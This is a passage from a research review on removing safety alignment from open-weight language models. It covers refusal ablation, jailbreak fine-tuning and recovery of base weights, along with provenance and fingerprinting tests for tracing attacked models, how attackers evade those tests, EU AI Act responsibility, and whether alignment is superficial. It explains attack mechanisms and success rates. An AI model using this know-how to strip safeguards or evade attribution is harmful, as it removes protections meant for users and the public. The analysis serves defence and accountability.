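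| Filtering the pretraining data | Tested on base models: the recovered model would lack the knowledge | Expected: the same | Tested: knowledge stays low unless the attacker also supplies it; effect on refusal untested | Untested; expected to restore compliance but not knowledge |

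## Who or what can a reversed model be traced to?

Suppose an investigator finds a model online that gives detailed answers to harmful requests. They may want to know which published model it came from, whether its dangerous knowledge came from the developer's training or the attacker's data, and who is legally responsible for it. The answers can involve different people, since a company may have trained the published model while the attacker supplied the dangerous knowledge.

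A provenance test checks whether one model descends from another, so it can identify a model's parent but not the person who altered it. Investigators need such tests because uploaders often don't name the parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no stated heritage.

### Comparing weights

Spectral DeTuning subtracts one model's weights from another's to estimate ranks, and the same subtraction can test whether two models share a source. If two LoRA models with rank-16 corrections share a source, the difference between their matrices has a rank of at most 32, whereas 4,096-by-4,096 matrices from different sources normally have a difference of full rank, 4,096. Rounding makes singular values (the sizes of the pieces in an SVD) that should be zero slightly larger than zero, so the tester counts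 only those above a small threshold.

Horwitz and colleagues tested this by adding a LoRA version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set of models made from version 1.5. The added model differed from each of the others by full-rank matrices, while the others differed from each other by low-rank matrices. But the developers trained both version 1.4 and version 1.5 from version 1.2. A full-rank difference therefore shows that two LoRA models have different immediate sources, but they could still belong to the same family.

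The same subtraction should reveal refusal ablation. Subtracting the true parent's weights from those of an ablated copy should leave rank-one differences whose columns are all multiples of the refusal direction, apart from rounding noise. This follows from the ablation formula, though no published study appears to have used it as a test.

Like Spectral DeTuning, the rank test doesn't work after full fine-tuning. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen instead measure the distance between two models' matching matrices and average it over the layers. In a family tree of 21 models, this average had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child links between the two models.

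The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which is the parent. To identify the parent, the researchers use kurtosis, which measures how much of the weights' spread comes from extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. Four weights of −1 and four of 1 have a kurtosis of 1. A weight of −2, six of 0 and one of 2 have the same average squared deviation, but a kurtosis of 4. In the models they studied, kurtosis rose during pretraining and fell during fine-tuning, so the parent of a fine-tuned model should have the higher kurtosis.

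*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates the probability of such a close match if the two models had started from separate random weights. The method found every related pair among 21 open models.

### A fingerprint from an ablated model

An attacker can disguise a copied model by rearranging its weights without changing its outputs. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) describes a fingerprint that these changes do not affect. It uses the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K from each attention layer, which together determine how strongly one token attends to another. Their product, W_QW_Kᵀ, stays the same if an attacker transforms one matrix and makes the compensating change to the other.

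SELF takes the largest singular values of this product, and the largest eigenvalues of a related product, from each of the first eight layers. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between these values after rescaling. Zhang, Xu and Zheng treat a distance below 24 as evidence of descent. The table shows distances from the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Distance from the base model |
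|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of the base model | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.633 |
| Refusal-ablated version | 0.633 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.0 |
| Ten unrelated models | Above 34 |

The ablated version and the instruction-tuned model have the same distance to four decimal places, probably because refusal ablation edits matrices that write to the residual stream, whereas the query and key matrices only read from it. The ablated model probably kept its parent's fingerprint exactly.

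This is good evidence that its parent was the instruction-tuned release. If someone had ablated the base model instead, the distance would have been about zero, as it would be for an exactly recovered base. But the fingerprint does not show that anyone removed the model's refusals, so an investigator would need another test to detect that.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng also fine-tuned Llama 2 to change its fingerprint. The distance stayed below 17 even after the model's performance collapsed. Pruning, which removes parts of the network, came closer to defeating the test. A version cut from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion had a distance of 23.3, only just below the threshold.

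Ablation is a harder case for a test based on refusal itself. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, average a model's refusal directions over its middle layers and compare two models by the cosine similarity of these averages. In one experiment, the method matched all 76 derivatives to the correct one of six families. In a separate robustness test, similarity to the parent was 0.97–0.99 after quantisation, 0.68–0.93 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.67–0.79 after merging, which combines the weights of several models.

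For two jailbroken models, the similarity fell to about 0.5, still well above the 0.1 or less between unrelated families. Xu and Sheng suggest that such a fall could reveal tampering with a model's safety training, but their results show that it can have other causes. A pruned Llama model had a similarity of about 0.3 to its relatives, and a distilled one, trained on another model's outputs, had 0.3 to 0.6. A low score is therefore a reason to test whether the model still refuses, but is not by itself evidence of an attack.

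### Identifying the family or the exact checkpoint

A test that finds every related model can still be useless if it also matches unrelated ones. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared their test, TrFP, with five others. They used 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. One of the tests, PCS, could not handle the seven quantised models, so its figures cover fewer pairs.

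| Test | What it compares | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations along chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes in activations between layers | 100% | 100% |

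All six tests used a similarity of 0.5 as the threshold, which was much too low for REEF. It gave unrelated pairs of models an average similarity of 0.73 and related pairs 0.89. A higher threshold would help, but the two groups overlap. Even after Tang and colleagues corrected a bias in the similarity measure, one Qwen3 base model was closer to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model than to its own instruction-tuned version. They suggest that models trained on similar text develop similar activations whether or not they share an ancestor.

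*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports a similar result from a test that compares the words favoured by models' late layers. Models trained independently on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for fine-tuned models with the same base. A close match on this test could therefore come from shared data instead of shared weights. The test also only narrowly separated a model's quantised copy from a different model. A model's similarity to its own 4-bit copy was 0.82–0.85, while the highest similarity between two different models was 0.81.

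Tests that compare weights raise fewer false alarms, but long training can defeat them. After Llama 2 was trained on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code, its ICS similarity to the original fell to 0.02, though its TrFP similarity was still 0.999. TrFP similarity averaged 0.88 after quantisation and 0.81 after merging, so a model's family could still be identified after these changes too.

Because of this robustness, TrFP can identify a model's family but would struggle to tell an exactly recovered base from the aligned release. All six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had a TrFP similarity above 0.999 to their base model. An investigator who wants to know which kind of reversal took place also needs a test sensitive to small changes in the weights.

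### Testing a model by its answers

If a suspect model runs on someone else's server, the investigator may see only its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for inherited mistakes, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two students give the same unusual wrong answers. Their test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model answers wrongly. The source must choose the same wrong answer confidently, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it.

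In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the source model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model matched the source on 10, about what random guessing would produce with four options. On randomly chosen questions, the instruction-tuned version matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1% among unrelated pairs. Even that rate can lead to many wrong accusations when few of the suspects are related to the source. If 10 of 1,000 suspects descend from it, the test would find about 9 of them and wrongly implicate about 10 others. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using the score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

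An earlier test relies on small preferences between tokens instead of mistakes. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) search for prompts that make the source model slightly more likely to begin its answer with one chosen token than with another. They then check whether the suspect model has the same preferences on about 300 such prompts. They tested this on 463 further-trained and 230 quantised models derived from five base models. Using only the generated text, the method identified 87–96% of the further-trained models and 81–98% of the quantised ones, depending on the base model. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models.

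The same method did far worse in the Stemma experiments, identifying only 7.1% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. One reason is that the experiments often gave the source model plain text and the suspect model chat-formatted prompts. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods identified 81.6%, up from 19.4%. But the method of Hu and colleagues still identified only 14.3% when the sources and most suspects used chat formats, so prompt format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Published accuracy figures therefore don't reliably predict how well a test will work on a model that is deployed differently.

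Attackers can also try to evade these tests. Hu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the exact prompts and token pairs can train a copy to escape detection completely, while one who knows only the general method almost always fails. Tang and colleagues similarly found that an attacker could destroy the similarity TrFP measures on the attacker's own test prompts, but it stayed above the threshold on prompts the model's owner had kept secret. Stemma takes its questions from a public dataset, and its creators did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

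The relatives that Hu and colleagues' method missed had often lost much of their general ability. For example, the missed descendants of one Mistral model scored about 20% lower than the original on benchmarks. If this pattern also holds for attacked models, a capable copy will be easier to trace than a badly damaged one.

### What an exactly recovered base reveals

No published study appears to have run a provenance test on weights recovered by Spectral DeTuning, but the recovered weights are almost identical to the base model's, so a test should give almost the same result for both. Such a test can link the recovered model to its family, and it can identify the exact checkpoint if the base model is public or the developer has kept a copy.

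Such a match can't show which aligned releases the attacker used, because the recovered model contains nothing from their separate training. Exact recovery would also remove any watermark (a deliberate, detectable signal) that the developer added during safety training, but not one already in the shared base weights. A developer who wants to trace recovered base weights must therefore mark them before safety training.

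The match also doesn't show how the attacker obtained the weights. A developer with the original file might be able to tell a stolen copy from a recovered one, since a stolen copy would be identical, whereas the weights recovered in the Mistral SFT experiment were typically off by a little less than 0.00000001. But saving the recovered model in a 16-bit format would probably erase most of these differences.

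A copy made by jailbreak fine-tuning or refusal ablation starts from the aligned release and normally keeps most of its traits, such as its chat format and style. It has at least two ancestors, the aligned release and the base model. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues designed a test for models with more than one ancestor in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026). The test repeatedly adds the candidate closest to the suspect model to a set, and stops when no remaining candidate is unusually close. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members.

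If the set included the base model but not the aligned release, that would hint at exact recovery. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that someone had fine-tuned a public base model on harmful answers.

### Did the capability come from the developer or the attacker?

Exact recovery adds no training data, and the attacker contributes only the calculation that recovers the weights. If a recovered model can explain how to make a toxin when the prompt doesn't contain the information, that ability came from the developer's training before the safety stage.

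Refusal ablation is similar. If a model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the 4,096 numbers in the refusal direction determine the whole edit, and they can't plausibly hold a body of technical knowledge. Any such knowledge in the ablated model was therefore almost certainly already in the aligned release, though the developer could have added it during pretraining or later.

Jailbreak fine-tuning on a small set of compliant answers mostly changes the model's willingness to help. Fine-tuning on a large specialist dataset can also teach it new facts or skills, as OpenAI tried to do when it trained gpt-oss on biology and hacking tasks. An investigator who has only the finished model can't tell from a single harmful answer where the knowledge came from.

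Comparing the attacked model with its parent on harmless questions about the same field can help show whether its knowledge came from the developer or the attacker's data. If the parent answers 70% correctly and the attacked copy 72%, most of the knowledge came from the developer. If the parent instead answers only 30% correctly, the attacker's data is the more likely source, unless the developer had used unlearning to suppress the knowledge and the attack restored it.

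For the same reason, comparing an exactly recovered checkpoint with the aligned release can mislead. If the developer used unlearning in the safety stage, the recovered model will contain knowledge that the aligned release lacks, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the attacker added it. Only a comparison with the original checkpoint can show whether the attacker did, and the developer may have the only copy.

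The weights can also provide clues about the training data. *Watch the Weights* describes a method that subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and uses SVD to find the main directions of change. According to the study, these directions correspond to newly acquired behaviours, and activations along them show when the model is using one. With this method, the study found that some commercial instruction-tuned models had been trained with a focus on marketing strategies or on prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

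Applying this method to an attacked model and its aligned parent could show which topics the attacker's data covered. But the main directions of change can mark topics that training suppressed as well as topics it taught. In models that had been through unlearning, the method detected use of the erased topics with up to 95% accuracy, and the researchers could also use it to bring back some of the "unlearned" information.

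Exact recovery makes this ambiguity worse. Subtracting the aligned release from the recovered base gives the weight change from safety training with its sign reversed. An SVD finds the same directions in a matrix and its negative, so removing safety training could look like new training by the attacker.

### Who is responsible under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act places the main duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and protect the model against theft.

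Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too, but rarely does. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate how much was used for the original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

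An attack that uses little computing falls far below this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and an attacker fine-tunes all its weights on 10 million. If each token takes about the same computing in both cases, the attacker would need about 667 billion tokens to reach one third, or 67,000 times as many. Refusal ablation and Spectral DeTuning involve no training.

The threshold measures how much computing the modifier used, but the legal blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a modifier may become a provider by significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It describes the one-third rule as a presumption and says that the Commission will judge each case individually. Removing refusals could greatly increase a model's risk with very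 little computing, so some small edits should arguably count as significant. The FAQ weakens this argument because it describes high computing use as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Even a modifier who passes the threshold must document only the changes they made and the new data they used, not the whole model. This documentation would reveal little about an ablated model, which has no new training data.

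Exact recovery fits these rules less well, and the FAQ does not cover it. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that anything the original provider does to a model after its main pretraining run counts as part of the same model's life cycle. The base model and the aligned release are therefore two stages of one model, but the developer may never have put the base model on the market. In that case, someone who recovers and publishes it is releasing it to the public for the first time, though they did not develop it and used little computing power. It is unclear whether either the developer or this person would count as the provider of that checkpoint.

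The original developer could still face questions about security. If the model poses systemic risk, the theft of a base checkpoint might be evidence that the developer failed in its duty to protect the model. It is less clear whether the developer would have failed in that duty if others calculated the base weights from several LoRA versions it had published, because no break-in would have occurred.

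Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, so someone who removes a model's refusals without becoming a provider may still be responsible under other laws for harm they cause with it.

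## In what sense is alignment removable?

Attackers can switch off refusals in many open models without necessarily removing everything that alignment training added. Further fine-tuning can shift an aligned model's outputs towards those of the base model, but in the most direct test the shift was incomplete and traces of the safety training remained. Only recovering the exact earlier weights is certain to remove all the effects of that training.

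### Three claims in one word

"Alignment is removable" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals can be switched off | Whether the model gives real help with harmful requests | The aligned checkpoint |
| The model can return to its pretraining distribution | Divergence between outputs, on many kinds of prompt | The base model |
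| Nothing of the safety training remains | The weights, or else the outputs and the speed of later learning | The same model without the safety training |

The second claim can be true when the first is false, because some base models refuse most harmful requests. The third is stronger than the second, because two models can give identical outputs and still respond differently to further training.

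Two networks can compute the same function but learn at different speeds. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights computes 6x with the weights (2, 3) and also with (1, 6). A small training step changes the product of two weights a and b in proportion to a² + b², which is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second, so the network learns nearly three times as fast with the second pair. Similarly, an attacked model could match the base model's outputs but relearn refusal faster than the base model would.

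### The theory of elasticity

Ji and colleagues offer a theory behind the second claim. They argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned further. If aligning a model p₀ on some dataset produces p₁, they define inverse alignment as using a much smaller dataset to turn p₁ into a model whose outputs are within a distance ε of those of p₀, however small ε is.

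Elasticity is a weaker property. It requires only that a simple operation on a small dataset can bring the model's outputs within some fixed distance of the original model's. The definition sets no upper limit on that distance, so an elastic model might not come very close.

The argument for elasticity relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, the text can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes about 3 bits and one with probability 1/2 takes about 1. Training a model to predict its data is therefore the same as training it to compress that data.

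Ji and colleagues model training as one model of limited size compressing several datasets. They add a small dataset, representing later fine-tuning, to the pretraining and alignment data. They prove that if the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force F acts on both, so the stiffer spring stretches less. In the analogy, a dataset's size |Dᵢ| is the stiffness, and the stretch is the change in the divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset:

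F ∝ |Dᵢ| × (change in divergence from Dᵢ)

Suppose the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data. Fine-tuning that raises the divergence from the pretraining data by 0.0001 would then raise the divergence from the alignment data by 1.

### Does the theory describe real fine-tuning?

Ji and colleagues interpret their theorem to mean that the model's compression of both the alignment and pretraining data gets worse, so the model moves away from both, but more slowly from the pretraining data. The theorem therefore does not show that the model returns to its pretraining distribution.

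The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas a real attacker trains only on the last one. The attacker's loss includes no pretraining data, however much there was, so pretraining can resist the attack only through the weights it produced, which the theorem does not model. The theorem also treats the datasets as independent, although a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request are direct opposites. Ji and colleagues name another assumption, about how probability is spread over possible texts, as the main limitation of their theory.

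The published proof also appears to have a sign error. It defines the normalised compression rate as a constant minus the relative compressed length, so a higher value should mean better compression, but the paper interprets it as worse. Under the theorem as written, both datasets compress better as the third one grows. The ratio between the two effects might still hold after a correction, but the argument that alignment is fragile also depends on their direction.

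The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. To test "resistance", Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and saved three successive checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 from the second checkpoint back to the first and 0.202 in the other direction. On safety data, the gap was sometimes tiny. For Llama 2 13B, for example, the losses in one comparison were 0.2320 and 0.2327.

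A lower loss could have causes other than a tendency to revert towards the base model. The earlier checkpoint's answers might just be easier to predict. Training also produced the earlier checkpoint on the way to the later one, which could make the earlier behaviour easier to restore.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested "rebound" by training Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models approaching their pretrained state.

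They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they reversed the order. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory predicts. But these tests scored only the safety or sentiment of the outputs, and such a score can return to its starting value even if other features of the outputs do not.

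### How far do the outputs return?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model's outputs return to what they were before safety training when its safety rate does. They gave small base models basic instruction tuning, trained them on safe answers, and then trained them on unsafe ones until the safety rate fell back to its starting value. If the outputs had also returned, the models would have assigned the safe answers no higher probability than before the safety training.

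In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the typical probability of a token in those answers was about 25% in the base model. After safety training and its reversal, it was 32% with 128 steps of safety training and 35% with 1,024. It did not return to the base model's value in any of the three runs. The unsafe training used similar prompts, so it may explain part of the increase, but it is less likely to explain why longer safety training left a larger trace.

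Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how far fine-tuned models were from the pretrained and aligned models. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen either at random or by gradient size, which indicates how strongly an example would change the model. Before this fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 3.2% on Llama 3.1.

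| Model and choice of examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

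In both families, the examples that damaged safety most also left the outputs closest to the pretrained model's, which fits the idea of elasticity. But Llama 3.1's outputs stayed much closer to the aligned model's in every case, even when attack success rose almost fivefold. Refusal can therefore weaken considerably while the outputs stay mostly like the aligned model's.

The table doesn't give the aligned models' divergence from the pretrained ones, so it can't show how far each model moved back. Part of the movement may also be stylistic, because many of the examples with large gradients had very short answers.

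The evidence that the weights moved back is weaker. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. In one part of Qwen2.5's last layer, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. In the middle layers, it was close to zero for both.

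### Bypassed or erased?

An attack could erase the mechanism behind refusal without fully restoring the earlier outputs. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs that this mechanism can survive. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 100 harmless examples, using both the released version of each model and a version to which they had added further safety training. The table shows attack success on a set of harmful requests.

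| Starting model | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 more safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 10,000 more | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 256 more safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, about 10,000 more | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

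The 85.7% attack success rate is the highest of 12 results, and LoRA did much less damage to safety with the same number of examples. Full fine-tuning also harmed the models in other ways. The Llama model that reached 85.7% lost 14 points on the MMLU knowledge test, while the Qwen model that reached 72.4% lost only 3, so the Qwen results are cleaner evidence that fine-tuning removed safety specifically.

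Guo and colleagues then looked for signs of refusal inside one of the fine-tuned Llama models. They applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which gives each possible output word a score at each layer. The scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal signal remained but no longer determined the answer.

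In another test, the researchers copied the last layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. They conclude that the last layer controls whether the model refuses or complies. But only the final output step comes after that layer, so copying its activations would restore nearly all of the preference even if earlier layers produced it.

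Refusal was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Starting the model's answer with an apology, which changes no weights, reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

Quick recovery would be stronger evidence if models without safety training learned to refuse more slowly, but Guo and colleagues do not report such a comparison. An experiment on Llama 2 suggests that these models can also start refusing quickly. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prompt containing a few sample answers cut the rate of harmful answers from 66% to 7% in the 7-billion-weight base model, which had no safety fine-tuning to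 restore.

The experiments by Huang and colleagues control for this better. The researchers reversed the safety training, then trained the models on safe answers again. The models all started this retraining with about the same safety rate, so a behavioural test at that point would not have distinguished them, but those with more of the original safety training relearned faster. The same effect appeared with film reviews and with training that makes models give harmful advice.

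*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers another, more ambiguous sign of survival. It found one direction in a model's activations for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. The researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

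*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families. According to the researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a model's internal judgement of harmfulness also survives fine-tuning that makes it comply. However, Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that the ability to judge harmfulness comes from pretraining, so its survival is weak evidence that any safety training remains.

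The evidence suggests that the attacks tested in these studies bypassed alignment rather than erasing it. The surviving refusal signal and the faster relearning are both evidence that some of it remains. But all the models in the two main studies had at most about 8 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues tested only two model families, mainly in English. Much larger models, or models with extensive reinforcement learning, might behave differently.

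### Is alignment a thin layer?

If a few examples can remove or restore refusal, alignment may be only a thin layer over what a model learned in pretraining, a view known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, who argued that models gain almost all their knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches them which format to use with users. Zhou's team had turned a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples.

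Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the idea by the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights. They found that a 151-kilobyte program could be enough for strong performance on some tasks. By this measure, removing refusal can take very little information. A refusal direction with 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number.

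In the same study, base models could reach strong scores, but sometimes only with programs of several gigabytes. Post-training shortened the programs needed for the same scores by several orders of magnitude. The study covers mathematics, translation and instruction following, so it doesn't directly measure how superficial refusal is.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer. They trained Llama 2 base models to imitate the chat versions by changing only the last layer, which turns activations into word scores. If alignment were entirely superficial in this sense, the altered models would match the chat models on everything.

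| Llama 2 7B | Base model | Base model with new last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| True and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |

The new last layer reproduced the whole safety gain but only about half of the gain in mathematics. On average across this model and a larger one, it reproduced 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. It matched the chat model's probabilities closely for about the first ten tokens of an answer, but less well after that.

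This is good evidence that changing one layer can be enough to make a base model refuse. It doesn't show that Meta's safety training worked this way, since the chat model may produce the same refusals through changes in many layers. The last layer is also large for a single layer, with about 131 million weights.

Critics object that the hypothesis underrates post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), who point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training than the hypothesis would suggest. The objection is stronger now that developers use reinforcement learning to add a large share of a model's practical skill.

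How fragile refusal is may also depend on how developers train it. Huang and colleagues taught models to refuse with one fixed sentence or more varied answers. At the same safety rate, the models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. Refusal could therefore be fragile partly because the training examples are too similar, which developers can change.

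### What survives when refusal is gone?

Another objection to the thin-layer view is that refusal is only one part of alignment. Developers also train models to follow instructions, tell the truth and admit uncertainty. A base model would often continue the text instead of answering a question, so an ablated model that still answers helpfully has kept much of this training. Calling such a model "unaligned" is therefore misleading.

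Models' ability to follow instructions seems to survive refusal ablation well. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) studied ablation as a way to stop models refusing legitimate legal work. Scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following changed by at most one point, while the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

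The results for honesty are mixed. In the same study, the ablated model scored 7.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Other ablated models also scored lower on this test. But the model was more faithful to its sources in one respect, because it toned down unpleasant content in 3.7% of summaries, compared with 12.3% before ablation. Neither test shows whether the model would deliberately mislead a user.

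Ablation can also change traits that seem unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave two aligned models and their ablated versions the same information about 60 Polish companies and asked whether each share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks. The models made 21,600 predictions and never refused, so any difference between the aligned and ablated versions' predictions was a side effect of the edit.

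| Change after ablation | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words | 3.7 → 2.7 | 3.5 → 1.3 |

Both ablated models were more optimistic and used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own predictions, but stated confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Their answers still followed the required format every time, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain these changes. The same person made both ablated versions, so other people's edits might have different side effects.

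Fafuła did not test the corresponding base models, so the changes could be a partial return to pretrained behaviour or something new. Running the same questions on all three versions of each model would help show which.
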